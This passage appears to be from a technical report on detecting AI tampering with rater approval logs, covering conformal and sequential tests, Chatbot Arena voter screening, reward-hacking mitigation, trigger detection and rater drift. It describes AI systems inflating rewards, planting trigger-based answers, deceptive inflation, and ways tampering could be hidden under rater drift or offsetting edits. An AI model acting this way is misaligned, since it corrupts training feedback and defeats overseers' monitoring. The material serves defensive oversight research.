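Conformal p-values avoid having to model forecast error at all. The company collects the gaps from *n* weeks known to be clean and counts how many were at least as large as the new one:

*p* = (1 + number of clean gaps at least as large as the new gap) / (*n* + 1)

If the new gap is larger than all 19 clean ones, the p-value is 1/20, or 5%. The clean gaps already contain the usual systematic error, so nobody has to estimate its size or assume that it follows a bell curve. The test is valid only if a new week with a sound channel would have a gap from the same distribution as the clean ones.

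The main drawback is that the test needs many clean weeks. With *n* clean weeks, the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), so reaching 0.1% would take 999 clean weeks, or about 19 years. Treating each day as a separate observation would give more gaps, but the days of a lenient week share an error, so they are not independent.

Reusing one clean set also makes the p-values for later weeks dependent on each other. If the clean weeks happened to have small gaps, every later week will look suspicious. Fisher's test, a standard way of combining p-values, assumes they are independent. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that with three new observations for every clean one in a large data set, a Fisher's test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time. This rate approaches 50% as the ratio grows. The paper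 provides a corrected threshold. Chiang and colleagues' method for finding anomalous voters on Chatbot Arena also combines rank-based p-values with Fisher's test.

### Looking every week

If a company tests its log every week, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Setting the alarm threshold at three standard errors reduces this probability to about 7%.

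Retesting overlapping data after every new observation can also produce many false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied how companies that use one AI model to score another's outputs can tell whether the scoring model has changed. He simulated what he describes as the usual industry practice, running a *z*-test at the 5% level on a moving window of recent scores each time a new score arrives. The test gave a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

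A single test at the end of a planned period can miss a real bias. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) gives the example of a weather forecaster who plans to test her forecasts after a year. If they are biased in one direction for six months and in the other for the next six, the errors may cancel and the test may find nothing. But if she notices the bias halfway through and tests then, the usual p-value is invalid because the data determined when she tested.

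Sequential tests are designed for repeated looks at the data. One approach fixes the number of looks in advance and raises the alarm threshold to compensate. Another uses e-values, which allow any number of looks without a stopping point chosen in advance.

An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is easiest to understand as the result of a bet. A sceptic starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the forecasts. Before each judgment arrives, she chooses her own probability of approval, *q*. For yes-or-no outcomes, Henzi and colleagues multiply her capital by

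*q*/*p* if the log records an approval, or (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) if it records a rejection.

This is the likelihood ratio again, one item at a time. If the forecast *p* is correct, the expected multiplier is *p* × *q*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = 1, so the sceptic cannot expect to make money, whatever *q* she chooses. Mathematicians call a fair betting process of this kind a martingale. Ville's inequality makes it safe to check her capital at any time, because under the null hypothesis the probability that it *ever* reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) uses this result. An alarm set at a capital of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off if the forecast is correct, and one set at 1,000 has at most a 0.1% chance.

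Suppose every forecast is 62% and the sceptic bets on 64%. Each approval multiplies her capital by 1.032 and each rejection by 0.947. After 6,400 approvals and 3,600 rejections she has about 5,200, well beyond either alarm threshold. If she had bet on 70%, she would have lost almost all her capital, even though she was right that the forecasts were too low. Her bets should therefore adapt to the results so far, and Henzi and colleagues do this by estimating *q* from earlier forecasts and outcomes. In their simulations, the practical version of their test was less powerful than the ordinary Hosmer–Lemeshow test. Chiang and colleagues also report low power for the e-value methods they tried.

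This test controls false alarms from checking the data repeatedly, but not from systematic error. Its null hypothesis is that each forecast remains correct even given everything logged before it. A week of lenient raters violates that hypothesis, because high approval on Monday predicts high approval on Friday. Leniency can therefore trigger an alarm as easily as tampering can.

Schuemie and colleagues measured both problems in the swine flu data, using a method that compared illness rates among vaccinated people with rates from the previous year. A test intended to have a 5% false positive rate wrongly flagged 28.0% of the negative controls over nine monthly looks. Correcting only for repeated looks reduced this to 18.3%, and correcting only for systematic error reduced it to 10.8%. Making both corrections reduced it to 5.4%.

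Changes in how an organisation collects data can cause systematic error too. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of weekly sequential testing in the United States, in which an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than a newer one. Earlier studies had led the researchers to expect the opposite. They found strong trends over time in the recorded seizure rates, most likely because data collection had improved.

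One solution is to build a tolerance into the null hypothesis. When monitoring the quality of an AI product, Li counts a decline as evidence only if average scores fall by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the approval log, the sceptic could bet that approval exceeds the forecast by more than, say, three points. The two-point gap would then earn her nothing, but she would also miss any tampering that kept the gap within three points.

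Alternatively, the sceptic could place one bet a week on the size of the whole gap, using the total standard error of 1.57 points. Small but persistent tampering can then build up into strong evidence over several weeks, even if more items in a single week could not reveal it. If systematic errors follow a bell curve and are independent from week to week, tampering that adds two points every week would typically bring her capital to 20 after about four weeks and to 1,000 after eight or nine.

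The weakness is the assumption that forecast errors are independent. Grob and colleagues found that inflation forecasts failed in distinct episodes, such as the price surge after the pandemic. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the user feedback loop among the places where a deployed AI system can drift. If raters became two points more lenient and stayed that way, the weekly gaps would look exactly like those from persistent tampering.

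### From an alarm to a probability of tampering

The chance that an alarm is right depends on how common tampering is as well as on the test's error rates, so a 5% false positive rate does not make an alarm 95% likely to be right. Suppose AI systems tamper in 1% of weeks, and the test detects 80% of those weeks (its power) and has a 5% false positive rate. Among 10,000 weeks, 100 involve tampering, and the test raises an alarm in 80 of them. It also raises an alarm in 495 of the 9,900 clean weeks. Of the 575 alarms, 80 are genuine, or 14%.

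If the false positive rate were 0.1%, only about 10 clean weeks would set off an alarm, and 89% of alarms would be genuine. Bayes' rule gives the general calculation:

odds of tampering after an alarm = odds before × (power / false positive rate)

The fraction in brackets is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an alarm is with tampering than without it. It is 16 for the test with a 5% false positive rate and 800 for the stricter one. If tampering is rare enough, most alarms are false even with the stricter test. For example, if only one week in 1,000 involves tampering, 44% of that test's alarms are genuine.

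A stricter threshold also makes small amounts of tampering harder to detect. With a total standard error of 1.57 points, a test with a 5% false positive rate has 80% power when tampering adds about 3.9 points, which means changing roughly one rejection in ten to an approval. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, tampering would have to add about 6.2 points, or change roughly one rejection in six, for the test to have the same power.

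The size of the gap is more informative than the fact that it triggered an alarm. For the two-point gap in the example, the likelihood ratio compares how probable that gap is under tampering of a given size with how probable it is if the channel is sound. If chance were the only source of forecast error, the ratio could be as high as 22,000, enough to raise a 1% probability of tampering to above 99%. Including the systematic error of 1.5 points reduces the ratio to at most 2.3, whatever size of tampering one assumes, which would raise the probability from 1% to only about 2%.

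The starting figure of 1% has to come from something other than the gap, such as direct checks of past records or knowledge of what the AI system can access. The gap also doesn't show who or what caused the corruption. A software bug that turns 200 rejections into approvals produces the same likelihood ratio as an AI system that changes the same 200 rows, so the calculation gives a probability of tampering only if tampering is the only possible cause of corruption.

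Additional measurements can rule out some explanations. Li had the current scoring model rescore, at regular intervals, a fixed set of items that people had already labelled. Changes in the product could not affect those old items, so a shift in their scores indicated a change in the scoring model. When he installed a newer scoring model, his method correctly identified it as the cause in all 60 runs. A company could likewise have its forecaster repeat its forecasts for a fixed set of old answers every week. If those forecasts stayed the same while the gap grew, a change in the forecaster could not explain the growth. The raters, the new answers, the software and the AI system would all remain possible causes.

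## How such tests have performed on AI votes and rewards

Researchers have tried several such tests on people's votes for AI models and on rewards in simulations. They were looking for dishonest voters, mislabelled data or AI systems that exploit a faulty reward, not changes to an approval log. But each test compares the feedback received with the feedback expected, and most of the trials give some idea of how often alarms were false.

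### Abnormal voters on Chatbot Arena

To find abnormal users on Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues ranked each vote among all past votes on the same pair of models. They counted a vote for the second model as 1 and a vote for the first as 0, then used the formula for conformal p-values, with past votes in place of clean gaps. The p-value is low when few past votes were at least as high as the new one. Suppose a pair has 99 past votes, 19 of them for the second model. A new vote for the second model has a p-value of (1 + 19)/(99 + 1), or 0.2. A new vote for the first model has a p-value of 1, because every past vote is at least 0.

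The method then adds up −2 ln *p* over a user's votes, as Fisher's test does, and flags the user if the total is too high. It checks each user at five points chosen at random from the first 100 votes, so that users can't predict the checks and behave well only for them. It divides the significance level by five to correct for the repeated checks.

For the trial, the researchers picked out 25 abnormal users by hand. These users had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times. The researchers also drew 25 normal users at random from those with at least 50 votes. At a significance level of 0.1, the results were:

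| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal users | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| Normal users | 1 | 24 | 25 |

The paper's summary gives a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 60% to 70%, but these figures don't fit the usual definitions. At a significance level of 0.1, the test caught 13 of 25 abnormal users, a true positive rate of 52%, and cleared 24 of 25 normal users, a true negative rate of 96%. The summary's figures also cover a significance level of 0.3, but they resemble the share of flagged users who were abnormal at 0.1 (13 of 14, or 93%) and the share of unflagged users who were normal (24 of 36, or 67%). The test therefore missed more abnormal users than the summary suggests and wrongly flagged fewer normal ones. With only 25 normal users, though, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%.

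The formula helps explain why the test misses abnormal users and rarely flags normal ones. If there are no ties, only votes for the second model add to a user's total. Fisher's threshold is based on an honest vote adding 2 to the total on average. But if normal users prefer the second model with probability *θ*, an honest vote adds only −2*θ* ln *θ* on average, which is never more than 0.74. Normal users will therefore rarely come near the threshold, and many abnormal users won't reach it either. Chiang and colleagues examined the misses and attributed them to users who behaved abnormally only some of the time.

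A more basic limitation is that the researchers identified abnormal users by their prompts, while the test used only their votes. Someone who types "hi" a hundred times may still vote honestly on the replies, and someone who writes sensible prompts may vote dishonestly. Because nobody knew which votes were bad, the trial could only measure how well strange votes predict strange prompts.

The test also needs many votes from each person. Chatbot Arena had collected about 243,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. A company whose raters each make hundreds of judgments a week would have plenty of data on every rater. But an AI system that altered the log could spread its changes across all the raters, and then no single rater would look unusual.

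A second platform uses the same test. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where researchers compare AI answers to questions about scientific literature. Votes from the public count towards the site's ranking only if the voter passes the anomaly test and agrees to the terms of use. Three of the paper's authors reviewed a random sample of the public's votes. Of the 133 they felt able to judge, they considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong.

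A test of voters is not designed to find occasional mistakes. Mistakes in 12 of 133 votes, or 9%, may be enough to matter, because Zhao, Rush and Goyal found in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that rankings can become unreliable when only 10% of votes are poor, whether the voters are malicious or careless.

### Voters who follow the public ranking

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* used public data from Chatbot Arena to simulate voters who might try to escape detection, unlike abnormal users who type "hi" a hundred times. The platform's operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking. The defence was the basic likelihood test, with an ordinary voter's preferences as the forecast. It flagged a user if the p-value fell below 0.01, and the paper measured how many malicious votes a user could cast before being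 flagged.

The test detected voters who favoured one model and otherwise voted at random. It missed voters who favoured one model but otherwise followed the public ranking, because usually voting for the higher-ranked model produces a probable sequence of votes. The test can miss extra approvals in a log in the same way.

The proposed remedy is for the defender to add a little random noise to the models' ratings before publishing them and keep the true ratings private. A manipulator who votes according to the public ranking will then reproduce its errors. For each user, the defender computes a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the altered and the true ratings explain the user's votes. Honest voters don't base their choices on the published ranking, so the true ratings should explain their votes better.

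In the simulations this restored detection, and more noise made detection more effective. More noise also made the public ranking less accurate, which the researchers measured as the average number of places a model moved. They aimed to make manipulation more expensive, and don't expect any such defence to stop an attacker with enough money to hire many people to vote.

A company could adapt this idea to an approval log by keeping the real forecasts secret and leaving a decoy copy, altered with random errors, where a tampering system might find it. If the log then matched the decoy better than the real forecasts, chance or lenient raters would be an unlikely explanation, because neither is connected to the decoy's errors. The company would not have to degrade anything its customers use. None of the trials described here used a decoy, and the method would catch only a system that found the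 file and relied on it.

### Investigating a surprising reward

In the voting trials, an unusual result leads directly to an alarm. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, instead treat an unexpected reward as a reason to investigate. Their method protects a reinforcement learning agent that is still in training, and it relies on two learned predictors. A reward model, *R*, predicts the immediate reward for an action, and a value function, *Q*, predicts the total reward that will follow. The method works as follows:

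1. The agent acts and receives a reward *r*.
2. If *r* differs from the reward model's prediction by less than a threshold *δ*, the agent adds the experience to its training data.
3. Otherwise, the method makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
4. It simulates how each copy would behave and scores the behaviour with the two predictors, which it holds fixed during the comparison.
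5. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores at least as well as the other, the agent keeps the experience. If it scores worse, the agent discards the experience and starts again from the beginning of the task.

The score for a simulated run of *n* steps is

score = Σ *γᵗR*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) + *γⁿQ*(*sₙ*, *aₙ*)

where the sum runs from *t* = 0 to *n* − 1, *sₜ* and *aₜ* are the state and action at step *t*, and *γ* is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The method averages the score over several runs. The reward that prompted the investigation doesn't enter the score. An experience that teaches the agent to chase a false reward will usually lower the score, because the predictors have not learned to expect that reward.

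The predictors must therefore start from clean data. In the simplest tasks, the agent first trained in a safe version of the environment that had no false reward. In the others, it started with data from random actions, which were unlikely to trigger the false reward. Without clean data, the protected agent behaved like an unprotected one. In the Box Moving task, some runs avoided the false reward after only 100 steps of clean training, and all ten did after 300.

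Opryshko and colleagues also prove a bound on the damage from a wrong decision. Suppose each score is within *ε* of the true return, meaning the total reward that the designers intended. The difference between two scores is then off by at most 2*ε*. Accepting an experience can make the forecast behaviour worse by at most 2*ε*, and the method never rejects an experience that would improve it by more than 2*ε*. If the simulation is exact,

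*ε* ≤ *εᵣ*(1 − *γⁿ*)/(1 − *γ*) + *γⁿε_q*

where *εᵣ* and *ε_q* are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function in any situation. With the settings for most of the simple tasks, *γ* = 0.95 and *n* = 30, the first term is 15.7 times the reward model's error. An error of 0.05, on a scale where rewards run from −1 to 1, could by itself contribute about 1.6 to the 2*ε* bound.

In practice the errors should partly cancel, because the same predictors score both copies. But the guarantee depends on the largest error in any situation, including those an agent might exploit, where clean data is likely to be scarcest. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time, so small losses could add up over many decisions.

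The experiments used four simple grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. Two of the false rewards imitate tampering quite directly. In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for delivering a rock from −1 to +10. In Reacher, a robot arm earns 50 points for staying in a small area for 15 steps, as if it were holding down a hidden button. Unprotected agents learned to exploit the false rewards, while protected agents performed about as well in all seven tasks as agents that learned from the true reward.

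Opryshko and colleagues also tried a simpler approach in which the agent ignores observed rewards after the clean stage and learns only from the reward model's predictions. The last column below shows whether this worked as well as training on the true reward.

| Task | Source of false reward | Were predictions alone enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays +5, but using it repeatedly moves the box the wrong way | Yes |
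| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut carries no penalty when the supervisor is away | No |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered | No |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch changes the reward for rocks | Yes |
| Reacher | A robot arm stays in one small area | Yes |
| Ant | Fast movement and hard impacts disturb a sensor | Yes |
| HalfCheetah | Running fast with the front close to the ground disturbs a sensor | Yes |

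In five of the seven tasks, a forecast made from clean data could replace the observed reward. Where the forecast was wrong, agents exploited its errors. In Absent Supervisor, nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. The result for Tomato Watering is harder to interpret, because the full method used a simulation there that showed which tomatoes were actually wet.

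In Box Moving, the researchers also tried discarding every experience whose reward differed from the prediction by more than the threshold, without investigating further. The agent lost useful data and never learned the best behaviour. In a version of the task where the unexpected +5 was harmless, the full method rejected nothing and the agent learned the best behaviour. A large gap was therefore worth investigating, but did not by itself justify discarding the data.

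The study also has weaknesses. When the researchers increased the number of supervisors on the screen in Absent Supervisor from one to ten, a purely visual change, the reward model's predictions became much less accurate and the method detected false rewards less consistently. In HalfCheetah, average performance was slightly below that of agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the method sometimes rejected legitimate experience. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with the method. In all but one extra test, the method also ran its simulations in the real environment, which a company could not do if it wanted to simulate its customers and raters.

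The threshold would be hard to transfer to an approval log because single approvals are much less predictable than the rewards in these tasks. The threshold of 0.05 used in the grid worlds would flag nearly every judgment for investigation, so the company would have to apply it to averages instead. The reward model also keeps learning from accepted rewards, so a system that inflated its rewards by less than the threshold could gradually raise the predictions.

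### Labels that disagree with a prediction

Confident learning is a method for finding mistakes in labelled data sets. It trains a model on part of the data, predicts the labels of the rest, and repeats this until every item has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. It flags an item if the model is confident that a different label is correct. The confidence threshold varies by label, since a model may be more confident about some labels than others.

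In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied the method to ten widely used collections of images, text and audio, then asked crowd workers to check the flagged items. On average, the workers confirmed that about half of the flagged labels were wrong. The other half may have been false alarms, since most of the workers did not reject the original label.

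Those labels mostly have a right answer, such as which animal is in a photograph. Approval depends more on taste, so a forecaster would probably mispredict more judgments that were recorded correctly. Confident learning also trains its model on the data it is checking. It can find scattered mistakes because they don't form a pattern the model could learn. If an AI system consistently changed rejections of one kind of answer into approvals, the model might learn to predict those approvals and flag the remaining genuine rejections instead.

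### A test for two kinds of answer

An AI system can also influence feedback through the answers it gives raters. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a language model to respond to prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that kept mentioning "AI" or a poor one that did not. Judges preferred the good answers. In 41% of the resulting comparisons, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Further training on these preferences raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19% to 100%.

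GPT-4.1 made most of the judgments, but 20 people who judged another 1,000 sets of answers showed the same pattern. Nobody altered the records, and every record matched the judge's choice, so a forecast of those choices would have shown no unusual gap.

Hahm and colleagues looked instead for signs that the model was giving two kinds of answer. For each of 200 prompts, they sampled 512 answers and used a language model's internal activity to convert each answer into a list of numbers. They divided the answers into those with high and low scores from the reward model, and used half of them to find the direction that best separated the two groups. They placed the other half along that direction and applied the dip test, which checks whether a distribution has more than one peak. They flagged a prompt if the p-value was below 0.01.

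The test flagged 50 of the 200 prompts for the altered model and two for an ordinary one. The threshold should allow 1%, or two prompts, to be flagged by chance. The large difference suggests that something was wrong with the altered model, though it comes from only one model of each kind. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", which gave a clue to the trigger.

The test was much less reliable at identifying which prompts contained the trigger. Its AUROC was 0.74, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger as more suspicious than one without it 74% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. At the 0.01 threshold, the test found 56% of the prompts with the trigger, and 44% of the prompts it flagged contained it.

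The paper also reports a false positive rate of 56%, but this appears to be the share of flags that were wrong. If all these figures describe the same 200 prompts, about 22 of the 50 flags were correct and 28 were wrong. About 39 prompts would have contained the trigger, leaving 161 without it. The false positive rate as usually defined, the share of prompts without the trigger that were flagged, would then be about 17% (28 of 161).

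That is still far above the 1% for the ordinary model. Hahm and colleagues suggest two reasons. The reward model had learned to separate better from worse answers even when none of them mentioned "AI", and the altered model sometimes gave both kinds of answer without the trigger. A test's error rate on a clean system may therefore be a poor guide to how well it identifies the affected items in a compromised one. In an approval log, a test that rarely raises an alarm in clean weeks could still flag many unaffected rows in a corrupted week.

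### How often the alarms were wrong

The summaries in both *Chatbot Arena* and *Alignment Tampering* do not clearly distinguish the share of clean cases that a test flags from the share of flags that are wrong. The share of wrong flags also depends on how common abnormal cases are, and half of the users in the Chatbot Arena trial were abnormal. That is why 13 of the 14 flags were correct even though the test missed almost half of the abnormal users.

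Some detectors, by contrast, ignore the reward and read what the AI system did. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models could detect when AI systems had cheated on their tasks, using up to 5,021 transcripts and other responses. At the same threshold, the false positive rate ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. The four strongest models with full results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long tasks involving tool use, where reading transcripts might add the most to an approval log.

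The last column of the next table estimates how many alarms would be wrong if only 1% of cases were bad. For the two language models, it assumes that they catch every bad case, so the real figures would be higher.

| Test | Bad cases caught | Clean cases flagged | Wrong alarms if 1% of cases are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena voters | 52% | 4% | 88% |
| Prompts in *Alignment Tampering* | 56% | about 17% | about 97% |
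| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reading transcripts | 100% (assumed) | 2.2% | at least 68% |
| GPT-5 Nano reading transcripts | 100% (assumed) | 35.3% | at least 97% |

In every row, most alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if each alarm only leads to a quick check, such as asking a rater whether a recorded judgment is correct. But an alarm would not justify discarding a week of feedback or concluding that an AI system had tampered with it.

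These error rates also come from cases that the researchers selected or created. None of the trials tested the full scheme of comparing an independent forecast with a log that an AI system could have altered. Their false positive rates may not apply to that scheme, where honest changes in what raters approve of, such as rising standards, could also make the log differ from the forecast.

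## Gaps without tampering, and tampering without a gap

Recorded approval can differ from the forecast without any tampering. Raters may become stricter, different people may take over the rating, or the AI system may improve. An AI system that tampers to earn reward will normally push recorded approval above the forecast. Other causes that raise it set off false alarms, while those that lower it can hide tampering.

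### When raters change their standards

The best evidence on changing standards comes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two AI answers and can pick one, call a tie, or vote that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It keeps only pairs in which both models had a fixed version, so a change in the votes on a pair should not reflect a change in the models.

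For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. Voters judged fourteen pairs at least 50 times in both an early and a late period. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Suppose approval of a company's assistant fell at the same rate, starting from 70%, while the assistant and the questions stayed the same. After six months, raters would approve of about 60% of its answers. A forecaster who had seen no data since the start would still predict 70%, so the gap would be −10 points, or about 1,000 fewer approvals a week than predicted. That is more than six times the total standard error of 1.57 points from the earlier example. An alarm set at 4.7 points in either direction would probably go off in the third month. The company would conclude that something was turning approvals into rejections,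 although every row in the log was correct.

Raters' standards can also loosen. Chen and colleagues cite research on an online labour market where average ratings rose sharply without a matching rise in quality. A similar rise in an approval log would produce a positive gap, just as tampering does.

Harsher votes on Arena could have had other causes, so the researchers tested several:

- **New voters.** Among 24,508 voter identifiers active for at least a month, votes from the same identifier became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived, judging by their first recorded votes.
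- **Harder questions.** After the researchers adjusted for the language, content, difficulty and length of the conversations, the trend was still 1.57 points a month.
- **Changes to the website.** Between changes to the voting page, the share still rose by 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on how finely the researchers divided the period.

The assumption that the models stayed the same is less secure. A fixed version can still behave differently if its operator changes its instructions or settings. The researchers checked the answer lengths of 40 models, and only eight were stable by their strict test. For pairs of those eight, the trend was smaller but still clear, at 1.16 points a month.

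### Reference items and comparisons

Chen and colleagues also tested whether they could measure the change in standards on some models and remove it from others. For each of 18 models, they estimated how the share of "both are bad" votes changed each month on pairs that didn't include that model. They then subtracted those changes from the votes on the model's own pairs. The average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Over six months, that would reduce the error from 8.4 points to 1.1.

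A company could apply this by saving a set of old questions and answers and mixing them, unmarked, into the raters' work every week. If approval of these reference items fell from 70% to 62%, the forecaster would lower its forecasts for new answers by eight percentage points. Saved answers are a stricter reference than the fixed models on Arena, because those models answered new questions.

The correction has its own sampling error. With 500 reference items, one week's approval rate would have a standard error of about two points, more than the 1.5 points of systematic error in the earlier example. Because standards change slowly, the company could average over four weeks, which would halve the standard error to about one point.

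The ratings of reference items also need protection. If an AI system turned one in ten rejections into approvals throughout the log, approval of the reference items would rise too. The company would mistake this for growing leniency among the raters and raise its forecasts, which would hide the tampering. The same raters should therefore judge the reference items on a system that the AI can't reach. If they also rated some of the items through the ordinary channel, a difference between the two sets of ratings would suggest a problem with that channel.

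A company can also ask for comparisons instead of verdicts on single answers. Chen and colleagues explain why these should be more stable with a simple model of a vote. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and *r* is the lowest quality the voter will accept, then

the voter rejects both if max(*q*₁, *q*₂) < *r*

the first answer is better if *q*₁ > *q*₂

A stricter voter has a higher *r* and rejects both answers more often, but *r* does not affect which answer the voter judges better. The votes from 2024 are consistent with this. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). In 2023, however, when there were far fewer votes, the stronger model's share at one point fell to 9.4 points below its initial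 level.

For an approval log, raters could compare each of the assistant's answers with a saved answer to the same question, and the forecaster could predict how often they would prefer the assistant's. A comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good enough to give a customer, so Chen and colleagues suggest recording which answer raters prefer and, separately, whether the answers are acceptable.

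### Changes in who rates

The people giving ratings can change even if no individual's standards do. On 7 August 2024, daily votes on Arena increased from about 5,800 to 7,500, and the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by 8.7 points. An influx of different voters may explain the increase in that share, although a new top-rated model appeared at the same time.

Approval also varies with raters' experience. In the same month, votes from identifiers with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely than other votes to be "both are bad". A company that replaced experienced raters with new ones might therefore see approval rise. It can check whether newcomers caused the gap by calculating it only for raters who worked throughout the period. If they did, the gap should disappear in this group. If an AI system altered rows at random, it would inflate these raters'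 approvals too.

If ratings are voluntary, the log contains only the opinions of customers who chose to respond. Suppose 20,000 customers receive answers each week and 12,000 of them are satisfied. If half of the satisfied customers and half of the dissatisfied ones respond, the log will hold 10,000 ratings with 60% approval. If instead 55% of satisfied customers and 42.5% of dissatisfied ones respond, the log will still hold 10,000 ratings, but approval will be 66%. The company can't detect this change from the number of ratings, so it has to contact a random sample of the customers who didn't respond.

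### Changes in the tasks and the rating page

A different mix of questions can change average approval too. If raters approve of 80% of answers about refunds and 50% of answers to technical questions, a ten-point rise in the share of refund questions raises overall approval by three points. A good forecast based on the individual questions accounts for this, but one that extrapolates last month's average does not. Calculating the gap separately for each type of question shows whether the mix is responsible.

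The wording and layout of the rating page can change the recorded judgments even when people's goals stay the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short stretches of play in a game where a vehicle loses a point per move, gains one per coin and earns 50 for reaching a goal. One stretch might score more points so far, while the other contains better decisions for the rest of the game. Showing people extra calculations or training them could shift which kind they preferred. Changing only the wording of the question also had a significant effect in some settings.

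A change to the page should cause a sudden jump in approval when it takes effect. But approval can also jump that day for other reasons, so it helps to know how large jumps are on ordinary days. On Arena, the share of "both are bad" votes jumped by an average of 1.6 points both at major changes to the page and at 36 arbitrary dates. A company can get clearer evidence by keeping a random group of raters on the old page for a few weeks.

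Software errors can cause similar jumps, and in that case the records are corrupt. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used data set for training AI models. Correcting the scores changed the top-ranked response in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release. A forecast might have exposed it sooner. Running saved button presses through the old and new versions of the software can identify such an error.

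### When the system really improves

A better assistant deserves more approval. If the forecaster doesn't recognise the improvement, recorded approval will exceed the prediction, and the company may wrongly suspect the assistant of tampering. Forecasters trained on old answers are particularly likely to miss the improvement.

Arena's votes show how large a gap can arise without tampering. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%, but for unchanged pairs it rose by 17.8 points. Better models had therefore offset almost all of the increase in voters' strictness. A forecaster who knew how much stricter voters had become, but thought the models were no better, would have expected a share of about 37%, more than 16 points above the actual figure.

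To check for real improvement, the company can have raters compare answers from the old and new versions on a protected system, without telling them which is which. For tasks with known answers, it can also measure accuracy. If the new version wins no more often than the old one and is no more accurate, real improvement probably doesn't explain the gap.

### Tampering that the average hides

A small gap is weak evidence that the records are sound, since a forecaster trained on an inflated log will reproduce the inflation. Routine checks may not reveal bad training data. Wu took a public set of human choices between pairs of answers, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs, and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10% of the pairs reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Statistical tests could detect the damage in the models' scores, but they required either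 several trained models or a reference model known to be clean. A company could train a reference forecaster on protected judgments and check whether it predicts lower approval than the forecaster trained on the log.

An innocent change can also offset tampering. If raters became stricter at the rate seen on Arena, an AI system could add 1.71 points of false approval each month and keep the gap at zero. After six months, about 1,000 of each week's approvals would be false. Protected reference items would expose this by showing that raters had become stricter while the recorded approval rate had stayed the same.

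Opposite changes to the log can cancel out as well. Suppose a system turns 300 rejections of overconfident answers into approvals and 300 approvals of cautious answers into rejections. The total number of approvals stays the same, but training now favours overconfidence. Calculating the gap separately for each kind of answer would reveal both changes. As with weekly testing, the company would need a stricter threshold for each test to limit false alarms.

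A system could do particular harm by altering close decisions. In Wu's experiments, swapping the 30% of pairs with the closest scores reversed the smaller reward model's preference in 40% of cases, compared with 23% when he swapped the 30% with the clearest differences. Forecasts for close decisions are also near 50%, so an altered value looks no more surprising than the original.

### Raters and forecasters fooled by the same answers

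An AI system can also gain approval by giving answers that seem better than they are. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote a mathematical analysis of this problem, calls the behaviour "deceptive inflation". In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview by Filan, he compares it to a child who is told to clean the house and sweeps the dirt under the couch. Behaviour counts as deceptive inflation if, compared with a system that does what people really want, it makes people overestimate the result by more and makes the result look better to them. The definition doesn't require the system to intend to deceive anyone, because it could learn the behaviour by trial and error.

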